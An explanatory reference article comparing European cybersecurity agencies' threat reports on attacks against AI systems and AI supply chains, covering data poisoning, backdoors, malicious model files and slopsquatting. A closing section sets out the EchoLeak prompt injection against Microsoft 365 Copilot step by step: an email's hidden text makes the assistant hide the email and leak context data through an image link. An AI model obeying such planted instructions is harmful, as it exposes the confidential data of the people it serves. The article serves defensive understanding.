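# European threat assessments of attacks on AI systems and AI supply chains

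## What European threat reports are, and the kinds of attack on AI they cover

A cyber threat report is an agency's public account of the attacks it knows of, who carried them out, what the attackers wanted, and what the agency expects next. European agencies have reported for years on ransomware, espionage and fraud. More recently they have had to cover attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which here means software built around a model that a computer has derived from data.

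An attack on AI targets an AI system or part of its supply chain: the data, models, software packages, download sites, build tools and connected services the system depends on. For example, a criminal might hide a command in an email so that the recipient's AI assistant follows it and sends out the contents of the mailbox. Having a chatbot write a phishing email is not an attack on AI, because the criminal is using the chatbot as a tool. The agencies often cover both attacks on AI and attacks that use it in one document, and they tend to give more space to the latter.

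### Who publishes the reports

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, dates from 2004. It contributes to EU cyber policy, works on certification schemes and supports the member states. Its best-known publication on threats is the yearly *Threat Landscape*, and it released the latest edition in September (ENISA, 2026). CERT-EU has the narrower job of defending the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) therefore covers attacks on them and on what CERT-EU calls their ecosystem, meaning the countries, sectors, suppliers and software connected to them. Only a quarter of the malicious activity in its data for 2025 concerned the institutions themselves.

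ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, publishes its threat reports on the website of CERT-FR, its incident-response team. BSI is Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The assessment team at the NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, combines classified intelligence with material from industry, universities and open sources. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, deals mostly with attackers' use of AI and has a short passage on attacks on AI systems near the end. Europol, the EU's agency for police cooperation, covers the criminal side of the subject, and ENISA credits Europol with helping on the yearly *Threat Landscape*.

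### Threat reports and security guidance

The same agencies also write security guidance, advice on how to protect a system. Guidance and threat reports describe many of the same attacks in similar words, so it is easy to cite one as though it were the other. ANSSI has published one of each on generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

ANSSI's *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024) is guidance for developers, administrators and managers who want to install a system based on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. It describes an example system, sets out six attack scenarios against it, and gives numbered recommendations. In the first scenario, the attacker tampers with a data source before training so that a particular query will later trigger a harmful action. In the last, the attacker takes over a plugin and inserts malicious code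 into an email that the system is composing. ANSSI does not claim that either attack has happened, and does not need to, because system designers have good reason to close a gap before anyone exploits it.

ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026) is the threat report, a twelve-page synthesis of the threat in 2025. It covers what ANSSI has observed and what others have reported, and its foreword refers readers who want recommendations to the guide. The guide's first scenario is data poisoning, the planting of false or crafted material in training data, but in the synthesis ANSSI writes that it is not aware of any such incident, though the risk exists. The two documents are consistent, but someone who read only the guide could easily think poisoning happens regularly.

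A threat report can also leave out a technique that is worth defending against. In its guide, ANSSI warns of indirect prompt injection, where text in an email, document or web page makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and cites research on it. The synthesis, published almost two years later, does not mention the technique by name in its pages on attacks against AI systems.

Some documents fall between the two types. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025) is a joint risk analysis that BSI, the NCSC and other agencies co-signed for that year's AI summit in Paris. It consists of risk scenarios, some with a remark on how hard or how plausible the attack is, followed by advice and a checklist. As a source on what attackers have done, it belongs with the guidance. Guidance does not cover everything attackers could do, either.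 Campus Cyber's *Guide d’implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (2026), which helps organisations put ANSSI's recommendations into practice, leaves out AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

### ENISA's catalogue of 2020

A report called a "threat landscape" may list what could go wrong rather than record actual attacks. ENISA first used the term for AI in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT was released, as the subtitle of a list of this kind.

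ENISA wrote *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) with a group of experts from companies, universities and public authorities, including BSI. The group sorted everything of value in an AI system into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. It then considered how each item could fail and recorded the possible failures as a list of 74 threats. Many of these involve no attacker, since the headings include outages, natural disasters, legal action and accidental damage, and some threats appear under more than one heading. ENISA drew on specifications, white papers and research literature, and said it had not tried to evaluate their assumptions. It also described the likely kinds of attacker, including criminals, states, insiders and business rivals, and noted that the list did not rank them by likelihood.

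The last of the method's five steps is to determine, usually from existing attacks, whether a system is vulnerable to the listed threats. ENISA reasonably left most of this step for later because it depends on the particular use. In its announcement, ENISA presented the catalogue as a baseline for policy, risk assessments and standards, with controls and guidelines to come later.

The catalogue is still useful as a checklist, but it provides little evidence of attacks. ENISA wrote that there had already been reports of malicious attacks on AI systems, but the three references it cites are weak support. One is about deepfakes, which are a use of AI rather than an attack on it. The other two describe demonstrations in which researchers showed that altered road signs could fool image-recognition models and that crafted inputs could fool medical ones.

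ENISA's general threat report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2026), draws on nearly 4,900 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. It excludes incidents outside that period, however serious they were.

### How an AI system is put together, and where attacks strike

ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, a short paper of definitions, treats an AI system as an ordinary computer system, a set of hardware and software components that together perform a function, except that at least one component contains a model produced by statistical learning. In learning, an algorithm processes training data and adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the outputs are good enough.

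Many organisations don't train their own models. A company that wants an assistant for its staff may instead download a finished model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models. Some models are stored in pickle, a Python format for saving program objects, and loading a pickle file can run code. In the guide, ANSSI recommends that organisations forbid pickle and use a format such as safetensors, which keeps the model's numbers strictly separate from executable code.

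The company's developers then write an application around the model using software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, often free and written by strangers. They may add a database of internal documents. When an employee asks a question, the application looks up relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The developers may also add plugins that let the assistant send email or change records in other programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

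In the 2026 synthesis ANSSI divides the openings for an attacker into three stages:

- **Training.** The attacker introduces corrupt or false data.
- **Integration.** While developers are building the model into a system, the attacker plants a backdoor, a concealed function that gives access or changes behaviour later on.
- **Querying.** Once people are using the system, the attacker injects false information to change an answer, or retrieves confidential information about a user's account.

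The 2024 guide has nearly the same stages, named training, deployment and production. Training matters even to a company that has never trained a model, because ANSSI counts it as part of the supply chain of any system in use. An attacker who compromises the training data also compromises the model and the systems that run it.

The attacks on AI in the European reports fall into roughly five kinds, which strike at different parts of this structure.

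| Kind of attack | How it works | Part it strikes | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions | Application and connected tools | Querying |
| Malicious models | A model file runs hidden code when someone loads it | Model file, model hub | Integration |
| Data poisoning | Planted material changes how the finished model behaves | Training data | Training |
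| Attacks on AI coding tools and development pipelines | The attacker gets harmful code into the software that developers are building | Software packages, build tools | Mostly integration |
| Software flaws, exposed servers and stolen accounts | The attacker breaks in much as into any other server or account | Servers, application, user accounts | Mostly querying |

Some of these attacks are only loosely attacks on AI. In slopsquatting, an attacker exploits the tendency of some AI coding tools to recommend software packages that do not exist. The attacker registers a package under one of the invented names and waits for somebody to install it. The attack starts with a query to a coding tool and does its damage when a developer installs the package, which may end up in a program that contains no AI. ANSSI still places it among the attacks on AI systems. Little in the last row of the table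 is specific to AI, but it is included because ANSSI and its partners singled out a break-in at the infrastructure that hosts an AI system as a particularly plausible and critical route of attack.

The names for attacks also vary between documents. ANSSI's guide uses "manipulation", "infection" and "exfiltration", while the joint analysis of 2025 uses "evasion", "poisoning" and "extraction" for roughly the same attacks. "Poisoned model" has two meanings. Some writers use it for a model that has learned from tampered data, and others for a model file that contains hidden program code. Scanning the file for hidden code does not protect against tampered data.

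These categories of attack exclude mistakes that involve no attacker. ANSSI treats wrong answers and hallucinations (statements a model makes up) as safety problems and limits cybersecurity to deliberate, malicious acts. It does recognize that a safety problem can lead to an attack. For example, if an AI system writes firewall rules that are too lax, an intruder may later exploit them.

### Four levels of evidence

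Catalogues, guides, risk analyses and incident reports are hard to compare directly. What one can do is take each attack and ask how far anyone has shown it to be real. The following four levels are this reference's own yardstick and do not come from any of the agencies:

1. Researchers have demonstrated the attack.
2. Someone has found the flaw in a deployed product.
3. Real attackers have exploited it.
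4. Real attackers have exploited it, and there is an identified European victim.

A hypothetical attack can pass through all four levels. Suppose a firm sells an AI tool that sorts job applications. Researchers hide a line of white text in a CV, and a language model on their own test machine ranks the candidate first and emails out the other applicants' addresses. This is a proof of concept, a demonstration without a real victim, so the attack is at level one. Some months later, a security company finds that the CV also works on the commercial tool. The firm confirms the flaw and fixes it, and as far as anyone knows, no customer has lost anything. The attack is now at level two. The firm then finds in its logs that somebody had sent dozens of such CVs to its customers before the fix, and that addresses did leave the system. It doesn't name the customers, so the attack is at level three. It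 reaches level four when a hospital in Lyon announces that it was one of them.

The levels grade the evidence for an attack and indicate little about the danger. In the example, the hospital had already lost its data when the public evidence was still at level two or lower. The step from level three to level four matters because European agencies write mainly for the people and organisations they protect, and an incident at an unnamed company somewhere in the world does not show whether any of them were harmed. The step does not improve understanding of how the attack works. The road-sign attack that ENISA described in 2020 is at level one.

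### "Likely", "plausible" and "reportedly"

Agencies seldom know things for certain, and they grade their statements with words such as "likely". In British assessments these words have fixed meanings. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, contains a scale called the probability yardstick:

| Term | Approximate probability |
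|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

"Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead, since it means that the analysts think the event will probably not happen. PHIA rates confidence separately from probability, as high, moderate or low, according to the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Analysts can judge something highly likely and still have low confidence in that judgement, because a single new fact could overturn it. PHIA also asks them to distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions.

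The NCSC applies the yardstick to every judgement and prediction, though its 2025 assessment does not attach confidence ratings. NCSC analysts wrote that the spread of AI through the UK's technology "almost certainly" gives adversaries more to attack, which means a probability of 95% or more. They also wrote that particular techniques, including prompt injection and supply chain attacks, can already give attackers access to wider systems. That sentence uses no yardstick term and describes what the techniques can do. Demonstrations by researchers would be enough to make it true, so on its own it supports level one or two but not level three.

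ANSSI attaches no numbers to its terms for likelihood. The one it uses most, "plausible", covers a wide range. In the synthesis, ANSSI calls it plausible that attackers will keep using generative AI, which hardly anyone would dispute. It also calls it plausible that skilled attackers' growing command of generative AI could lead to full or nearly full automation of an attack in the short or medium term, which is a much bolder forecast. Translating the word into a percentage, or into the British "likely", would therefore be a mistake.

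French writers can also use the conditional, as in *aurait utilisé* ("reportedly used"), to pass on another party's claim without vouching for it, which English readers can miss. ANSSI uses this form for several reported cases of state-linked groups using AI services, with Google, Microsoft or a security firm as the source. In the same paragraph, it uses the plain past tense for websites, apparently made with generative AI, that it found in its own investigations. A translation that drops this distinction makes it hard to tell secondhand claims from ANSSI's own observations. Writers can also use the conditional for mere possibility, as in *pourrait* ("could"), without claiming that anything has happened.

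"Reportedly" can qualify a whole claim or only part of it. When CERT-EU writes that Russia-linked attackers "reportedly" targeted people attending a conference in Brussels, the word applies to the whole event. CERT-EU also describes a "reportedly China-linked" group that turned an AI agent against companies and governments, where only the link to China is in doubt and the attack is stated as fact.

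## What the agencies conclude overall about attacks on AI systems

ENISA concluded that people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. Other agencies have addressed narrower questions. ANSSI has written about which attacks on AI systems are most credible and which it has never seen, and the NCSC has written about how many more targets attackers now have. CERT-EU's summary of 2025 covers attackers who use AI.

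### ENISA's comparison

The comparison comes from a passage in the *Threat Landscape 2025* that Boutemeur and colleagues headed "Predictable use of AI". The passage describes AI systems both as tools for attackers and as targets, but it is mostly about tools, with examples such as phishing emails, cloned voices and malware written with a chatbot's help. Of the 34 sources in its footnotes, 21 concern attackers' use of AI, six concern AI as a target, and seven concern fake websites and installers that pose as AI products, such as DeepSeek or Canva's image generator, to spread malware. Those fakes are not attacks on AI, because the criminals exploit a product's popularity without touching the product itself. The footnote counts are a rough guide to what ENISA paid attention to, not to how often each kind of incident happens.

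ENISA says that attackers targeted the AI supply chain, reportedly by distributing tampered models and software packages. It also describes how instructions can be slipped to AI coding assistants through their configuration files, and mentions slopsquatting as a newly coined term. It lists flaws in Langflow (a tool for building AI applications), Microsoft 365 Copilot and software connected with ChatGPT, but does not say there whether anyone had exploited them. The tampered models and packages therefore reach level three, qualified by "reportedly", and the passage supports only level one or two for the rest.

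Another case, in a different part of the report, dates from late 2024, when attackers compromised several companies' Chrome extensions. Boutemeur and colleagues note that the attackers favoured extensions related to AI and to virtual private networks. ENISA treats this as an attack on the software supply chain in general. The case is also level three, and whether it counts as an attack on AI depends on how much of an "AI extension" one considers an AI system.

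### The study behind the comparison

ENISA writes that "publicly available evidence suggests" that misuse is more frequent, and adds that researchers have produced several proofs of concept for subverting AI models. It cites one source for this sentence, a study by researchers from three parts of Google. It does not present the comparison as a finding from its own 4,875 incidents.

For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used a commercial-style monitoring tool that gathers posts and articles from millions of sources, and searched news sites and blogs manually by keyword. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 191 cases. Two of the researchers independently read each report and identified the tactics used, then settled disagreements by discussion. They also noted the goal behind each case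 when the report was clear enough for an educated guess.

This study counts both attacks on AI systems and harmful uses of them as "misuse", so the two can be compared. It excludes accidents and made-up answers unless somebody caused the harm deliberately. Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploiting what the systems can do, such as imitating a person's voice. The rest were attempts to compromise the systems.

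A case can involve several tactics, so the researchers' breakdown by tactic and goal has more entries than there are cases, 249 in all. Attacks on AI systems account for 30 of them, or 12%:

| Tactic, as Marchal and colleagues define it | Research or testing | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: manipulating the text instructions given to a system | 11 | 0 |
| Jailbreaking: removing a model's restrictions altogether | 4 | 0 |
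| Poisoning: corrupting training data | 3 | 1 |
| Data exfiltration: obtaining the training data | 3 | 0 |
| Adversarial input: making small changes to an input so that the model errs | 2 | 0 |
| Privacy compromise: revealing personal information from the training data | 2 | 0 |
| Model diversion: repurposing a model against its developers' intentions | 1 | 1 |
| Steganography: hiding messages in a model's output | 1 | 0 |
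| Model extraction: obtaining a model's design or parameters | 1 | 0 |

Only two entries describe something other than research. One is a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them without permission. The other is FreedomGPT, a chatbot offered without the usual content restrictions. Neither case involved anyone breaking into a company's AI system or stealing data through one. Almost everything the study has on attacks against AI is at level one or two of the four levels of evidence.

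This study is careful but gives weak support for a statement about 2024 and 2025. Its last cases date from March 2024, before ENISA's reporting period began that July. Marchal and colleagues call their results a snapshot and expected misuse to change as models became more agentic and more deeply built into everyday services. An attacker has more to gain from an assistant that can read a mailbox and send messages than from a chatbot that only answers questions.

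Relying on media reports also distorts this comparison. Someone who fakes a video of a politician wants people to see it, and journalists will write about it. A company that loses documents through its AI assistant may not notice, and if it does, it has every reason to keep quiet. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert attacks may be underrepresented and that there may have been more than two real-world compromises. Their keyword list probably contributed to the problem, because it includes "deepfake", "harass", "fake" and "attack" but not "injection", "poison" or "vulnerability", which a security researcher would be likely to use. The monitoring tool may have caught some of what the keywords missed.

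ENISA's comparison also includes many cases far from what a security team deals with. The largest group of entries in the study, 66 of them, concerns attempts to sway public opinion, and the next largest concerns making money, for instance from mass-produced books and sexual images of celebrities. Only three entries have a cyberattack as their goal. If only those three and the 45 for scams and fraud are counted, misuse still outnumbers compromises of AI systems by 48 to two. ENISA is probably right that misuse is more common, because most of the misuse in the study needed hardly any technical skill, whereas compromising an AI system usually needs some. But the study doesn't support applying the "nine in ten" figure to European cyberattacks today.

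Rarer types of attack can do more damage than common ones. Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it stop responding, made up 77% of the incidents in the 2025 edition of ENISA's report. Most came from hacktivists, people who attack for political reasons, and only 2% of hacktivist incidents disrupted a service. Ransomware was much rarer, but ENISA considered it the most damaging threat in the EU.

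### Are attacks on the AI supply chain "on the rise"?

ENISA's press release for the same edition, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, makes a stronger claim: "Attacks on the AI supply chain are on the rise." This does not contradict the comparison in the report, since attacks on AI could be rarer than misuse and still be increasing. But showing a trend requires figures for at least two periods.

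The press release gives no figure for attacks on AI systems. It does give one for AI-supported phishing, which ENISA puts at more than 80% of the social engineering observed worldwide by early 2025.

The corresponding passage of the report gives no count either. Boutemeur and colleagues write there that they observed "the targeting of the AI supply chain", but do not say that it had grown. Their statistical overview divides incidents by type, how attackers got in, objective and broad category of threat. Supply chain risks account for 10.6% in the last breakdown, but that figure covers third-party providers and dependencies of every kind, and there is no separate category for AI. They also report that the number of newly disclosed software flaws rose by 27%, to 42,595, without separating out AI software.

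Two statements in the report come closer to the press line. The first is that companies are building AI into their systems, which creates a "potentially vulnerable new attack surface". This describes growing exposure, which can continue for a long time before attackers take an interest. The second is that attacks using malicious browser extensions surged in late 2024, including the campaign against AI-related extensions. These attacks did happen, but the AI-related ones were a single campaign, and most AI supply chains contain no browser extensions.

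Boutemeur and colleagues also warn, in their chapter on method, that more reporting of a threat does not necessarily mean more of the threat, and may reflect what the audience is interested in. That applies here, because few subjects interested the security industry more than AI in those twelve months. The press line may well be true, if only because the starting point was so low that a handful of cases would count as a rise, but without a number it is weak evidence.

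The executive summary could similarly mislead a hurried reader. It lists "model poisoning techniques" alongside jailbroken models and synthetic media as things adversaries use to be more effective. The passage on AI describes the distribution of tampered models and packages, but gives no evidence of criminals corrupting the training data of someone else's model.

### ENISA's reports of 2026

The next edition of the *Threat Landscape* covers the calendar year 2025 and draws on 8,257 incidents. In the executive summary, ENISA reports that criminals, state-linked groups and groups that run disinformation campaigns all continued to integrate AI into their operations. ENISA's press release of 22 September, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, lists AI among its five highlights, and ENISA expects attackers to increasingly use emerging models to support malicious operations.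 In the trade press, the summary line of *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) also refers to a "growing misuse of AI systems".

All three statements are about AI as a tool. They don't show how many attacks on AI systems ENISA recorded in 2025, or whether there were more than before.

Comparing the two editions would not easily settle that. Both reporting periods include the first half of 2025, so an attack in March 2025 could appear in both. The total number of incidents also rose by more than two thirds, while the share of DDoS attacks fell from 77% to 51%. A change that large in the mix of incidents could come from changes in what attackers did, in how ENISA collected incidents, or both, and it would affect any figure for AI.

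For the ordinary supply chain, by contrast, ENISA has evidence at level four. Pogorelec describes one of ENISA's examples, in which ransomware hit an IT supplier in Sweden and disrupted systems that about 200 local and regional authorities used for human resources. The 2026 edition also covers compromised software libraries and code repositories, which are the kind of components developers also use to build AI applications. This makes attacks on AI supply chains more plausible, although the Swedish case was not an example of one.

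ENISA published a broader assessment on 10 November 2026, its two-yearly report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union. *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency rated the threat level for 2025 and 2026 as "substantial" and pointed to geopolitical instability and breakthroughs in AI. The report also measures how well prepared the member states are. They averaged 71.53 out of 100 on an index of maturity, capabilities and resources, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026).

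ENISA's "substantial" rating applies to cyber threats to the EU as a whole, so it isn't the agency's view of attacks on AI. The report covers AI's effect on attack and defence generally. According to the headline of Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026), AI is also shortening the time defenders have to fix a flaw before somebody exploits it. This affects AI systems because their software has flaws like any other, but it affects other systems, such as mail servers, just as much.

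### ANSSI, BSI and the NCSC

In February 2025, ANSSI judged that the classic attack scenarios were the most credible ones against AI systems. The joint risk analysis for that month's Paris summit singles out one such scenario, a break-in at the hosting infrastructure.

Suppose a law firm has connected an AI assistant to its archive, and a competitor wants the files. The competitor could try to write a question that makes the model reveal them, but this may take many attempts and may stop working after the next update. The competitor could instead buy an administrator's stolen password and copy the archive. The password works whichever model the firm uses, and criminals have traded in passwords for decades.

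By "most credible", ANSSI meant most plausible, and it did not claim to have counted attacks and found the classic ones more common. Still, a company can use this judgement to decide where to spend money first. It also usefully corrects catalogues that give an exotic attack on a model's parameters as much space as an unpatched server.

ANSSI has made two "none known" statements, but together they do not amount to a claim that France has seen no attacks involving AI. One, in its synthesis of February 2026, is about data poisoning, which is only one way of attacking an AI system. It does not cover prompt injection, malicious model files or stolen accounts. The other is about attacks carried out with AI and has no bearing on whether anyone has attacked an AI system.

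The statement on training data is reassuring only to the extent that ANSSI would be likely to hear of a case. Ransomware victims can tell they have been attacked, but the owner of a poisoned model may never find out. If someone has poisoned a model to misbehave only in response to one particular query, as in the first scenario of ANSSI's guide, it will otherwise work normally. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence that poisoning is not causing frequent, obvious harm in France, but weaker evidence that nobody has tried it.

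The NCSC looked further ahead, to 2027, and judged that the spread of AI "almost certainly" gives adversaries more to attack. This is compatible with everything ANSSI wrote, because a country can acquire thousands of poorly protected AI systems in a year when its security agency learns of no poisoned model. The NCSC's wording therefore supports a forecast of more attacks much better than a claim that many have already happened.

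### CERT-EU

In its summary of 2025, CERT-EU writes that attackers "increasingly turned to artificial intelligence to sharpen their attacks", which again concerns the use of AI as a tool. It tracked 174 threat actors during the year, up from 110, and judged that the EU institutions had critical exposure to five of them.

In its forecasts, CERT-EU mentions AI under social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access, which it expects AI to make much more scalable. The forecast most relevant to attacks on AI, though it does not use the term, is that supply chain attacks will move beyond code and deeper into the connections between online services, where one service has standing permission to read or change data in another. An AI assistant with access to a mailbox and a customer database depends on such permissions. An attacker who takes over the assistant's supplier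 could inherit them, and the same is true of a calendar app and its supplier.

CERT-EU's main recommendation is to patch internet-facing systems promptly. Based on its 2025 data, it calls this the most effective single measure. The advice applies to all systems, not just AI, and fits ANSSI's view that attackers will most likely enter AI systems by a familiar route.

### The judgements compared

The last column applies the four levels of evidence to attacks on AI only.

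| Agency | Date | Judgement | Level of evidence for attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | February 2025 | Classic attack scenarios are the most credible against AI systems | None claimed; a judgement of plausibility |
| ANSSI, BSI, NCSC and others | February 2025 | A break-in at the hosting infrastructure is a particularly plausible and critical route | None claimed; risk scenarios |
| NCSC | May 2025 | The spread of AI "almost certainly" gives adversaries more to attack | One or two |
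| ENISA: Boutemeur and colleagues | October 2025 | Misuse of AI tools "occurs more frequently" than efforts to compromise AI systems | Three for tampered models and packages ("reportedly"); one or two for most other examples |
| ENISA: press release on the 2025 edition | 2025 | Attacks on the AI supply chain are "on the rise" | No figure given |
| ANSSI | February 2026 | No known incident of training-data manipulation, though the risk exists | No real case known |
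| CERT-EU: summary of 2025 | 2026 | Attackers increasingly used AI "to sharpen their attacks" | Not applicable; AI as a tool |
| ENISA: press release on the 2026 edition | September 2026 | Attackers will increasingly use emerging AI models | Not applicable; AI as a tool |
| ENISA, as reported by Kitson | November 2026 | The overall cyber threat level in the EU is "substantial" | Not applicable; a rating of all cyber threats |

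## Prompt injection against office assistants: the Microsoft 365 Copilot case

An office assistant reads a company's email and documents so that employees can ask questions about them. Anyone can email the company, so an outsider can get text to the assistant without breaking into the company's systems. ENISA's 2025 report refers to EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025.

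### Why a language model cannot separate instructions from data

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a single sequence. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise the week's emails, the application joins its developers' instructions, the employee's request and the text of the emails into one prompt. If an email contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the most likely continuation may be one that carries it out.

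An attacker who can type into a chatbot can inject instructions directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model will later read, which requires no account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the indirect form to a 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, in which hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules.

Many programmers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack almost 30 years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website pastes text from its search box directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL may be able to read or change the entire database. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they send the database a command with a blank in it and supply the visitor's text separately. The database never treats that text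 as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from instructions. Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train a model to prioritise the real ones, or mark which parts of a prompt are data. All three add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not make. Marking the data makes an attack harder, but the model may still follow an instruction in it.

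David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

This argument is about what developers can guarantee, so it holds even if most attacks fail. A filter might stop 99 malicious emails out of 100, but an attacker can keep rewording a message. David C is therefore sceptical of filters that look for known phrases and of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. The argument applies to current models, and a different design could change the conclusion.

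### How EchoLeak worked

Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, assumed an attacker who had no access to the victim's company and could only send email to an employee. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack in detail. In outline it had four stages:

1. **A message arrives.** It has no attachment or malware and looks like ordinary business text. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the message was worded as a request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through.
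2. **The assistant retrieves the message.** Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question to which the email seems relevant. Copilot then adds the email to the prompt, next to the internal material it has found.
3. **The hidden text steers the answer.** The model picks out sensitive details from the prompt and writes them into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter for external links, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The email also instructs Copilot not to mention it.
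4. **The data leave through the link.** The address appears in the answer as the location of an image, and the employee's program loads images automatically. The program was only supposed to load them from approved sites. A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch other addresses on request, however, and passed this one on to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the malicious email. An attacker could easily meet this condition by sending several emails on different subjects.

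Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers about the flaw, explains that the attack could leak whatever was in the model's context at that moment, but the attacker could not simply copy the whole mailbox. The context included the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. An employee's question about a planned merger would therefore have exposed much more than a question about the canteen menu.

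Accounts differ on how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of anyone using prompt injection to actually steal data from an AI system in everyday use. On the day of the disclosure, developer Simon Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) instead described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs makes a narrower claim, consistent with both accounts, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only certain data, and that EchoLeak had neither limitation.

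Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their title. The flaw existed in a real product, but only researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

### Severity and repair

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). News reports usually quoted the higher figure.

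The entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows where the two ratings differ. Under both, an attacker could strike over the network, without an account or any action by the user, and expose confidential data on a large scale. Microsoft's rating also includes damage beyond the flawed component and the alteration of some data, while the American database's rating includes neither. Both scores measure how easy and how harmful an attack would be, not whether one took place.

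Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. The attack no longer worked by the time Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

Sources differ on what Microsoft said about whether customers were affected. Aim Labs writes that Microsoft confirmed that none were. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw "in the wild", meaning outside research. Reddy and Gujral report only that Microsoft had no evidence of exploitation. This last claim is the weakest and the easiest to defend, because a search of server logs can seldom prove that no attack took place. Aim Labs adds that Copilot's default settings very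 likely left most organisations open to the attack until the fix.

EchoLeak can have a permanent fix even though, in the NCSC's view, prompt injection may never have one, because the attack depended on a chain of weaknesses and only some were specific to AI. The link filter overlooked one way of writing a link, and an approved service would fetch any address. Both are ordinary web security problems that programmers know how to solve. Fixing either one would have stopped the automatic theft, even if the model still followed the attacker's instructions. The model's tendency to follow such instructions remains, and the next attacker can combine it with a different way to send data out.

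Aim Security's Gruss similarly told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points along the chain and failed at each. Gruss expected a lasting solution to require a fundamental redesign. Aim sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about them, but Microsoft's own critical rating leaves little doubt that the flaw was serious.

### ENISA's description of the flaw

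The disclosure came 19 days before the reporting period for ENISA's 2025 edition ended. Boutemeur and colleagues mention the flaw in a single sentence, citing "the critical remote code execution vulnerability discovered in Langflow or Microsoft 365 Copilot" as evidence that AI software has vulnerabilities like any other software. A footnote refers to Aim Labs' post on EchoLeak.

Remote code execution means that an attacker runs a program of their choice on somebody else's computer. With EchoLeak, the attacker ran no program on the victim's computer or on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft classified the flaw as information disclosure. Neither severity rating includes any loss of availability, which a rating for remote code execution normally would, because someone who can run programs on a machine can usually also shut it down. The ENISA sentence is therefore wrong about Copilot, unless the description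 was meant only for Langflow, the other product named there.

The mistake matters because a security team that suspects remote code execution looks for unfamiliar programs on its machines and installs updates. With EchoLeak, it would have found no such program and had no update to install. The useful measures were to stop Copilot from reading external email or to label sensitive documents so that Copilot would not use them. According to Aim Labs, Microsoft's software offered both.

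It also makes the case hard to find for readers searching the report for prompt injection. ENISA's passage on AI never uses that term, either for EchoLeak or for the hidden instructions in the settings of coding tools.

### Advice from the NCSC and BSI

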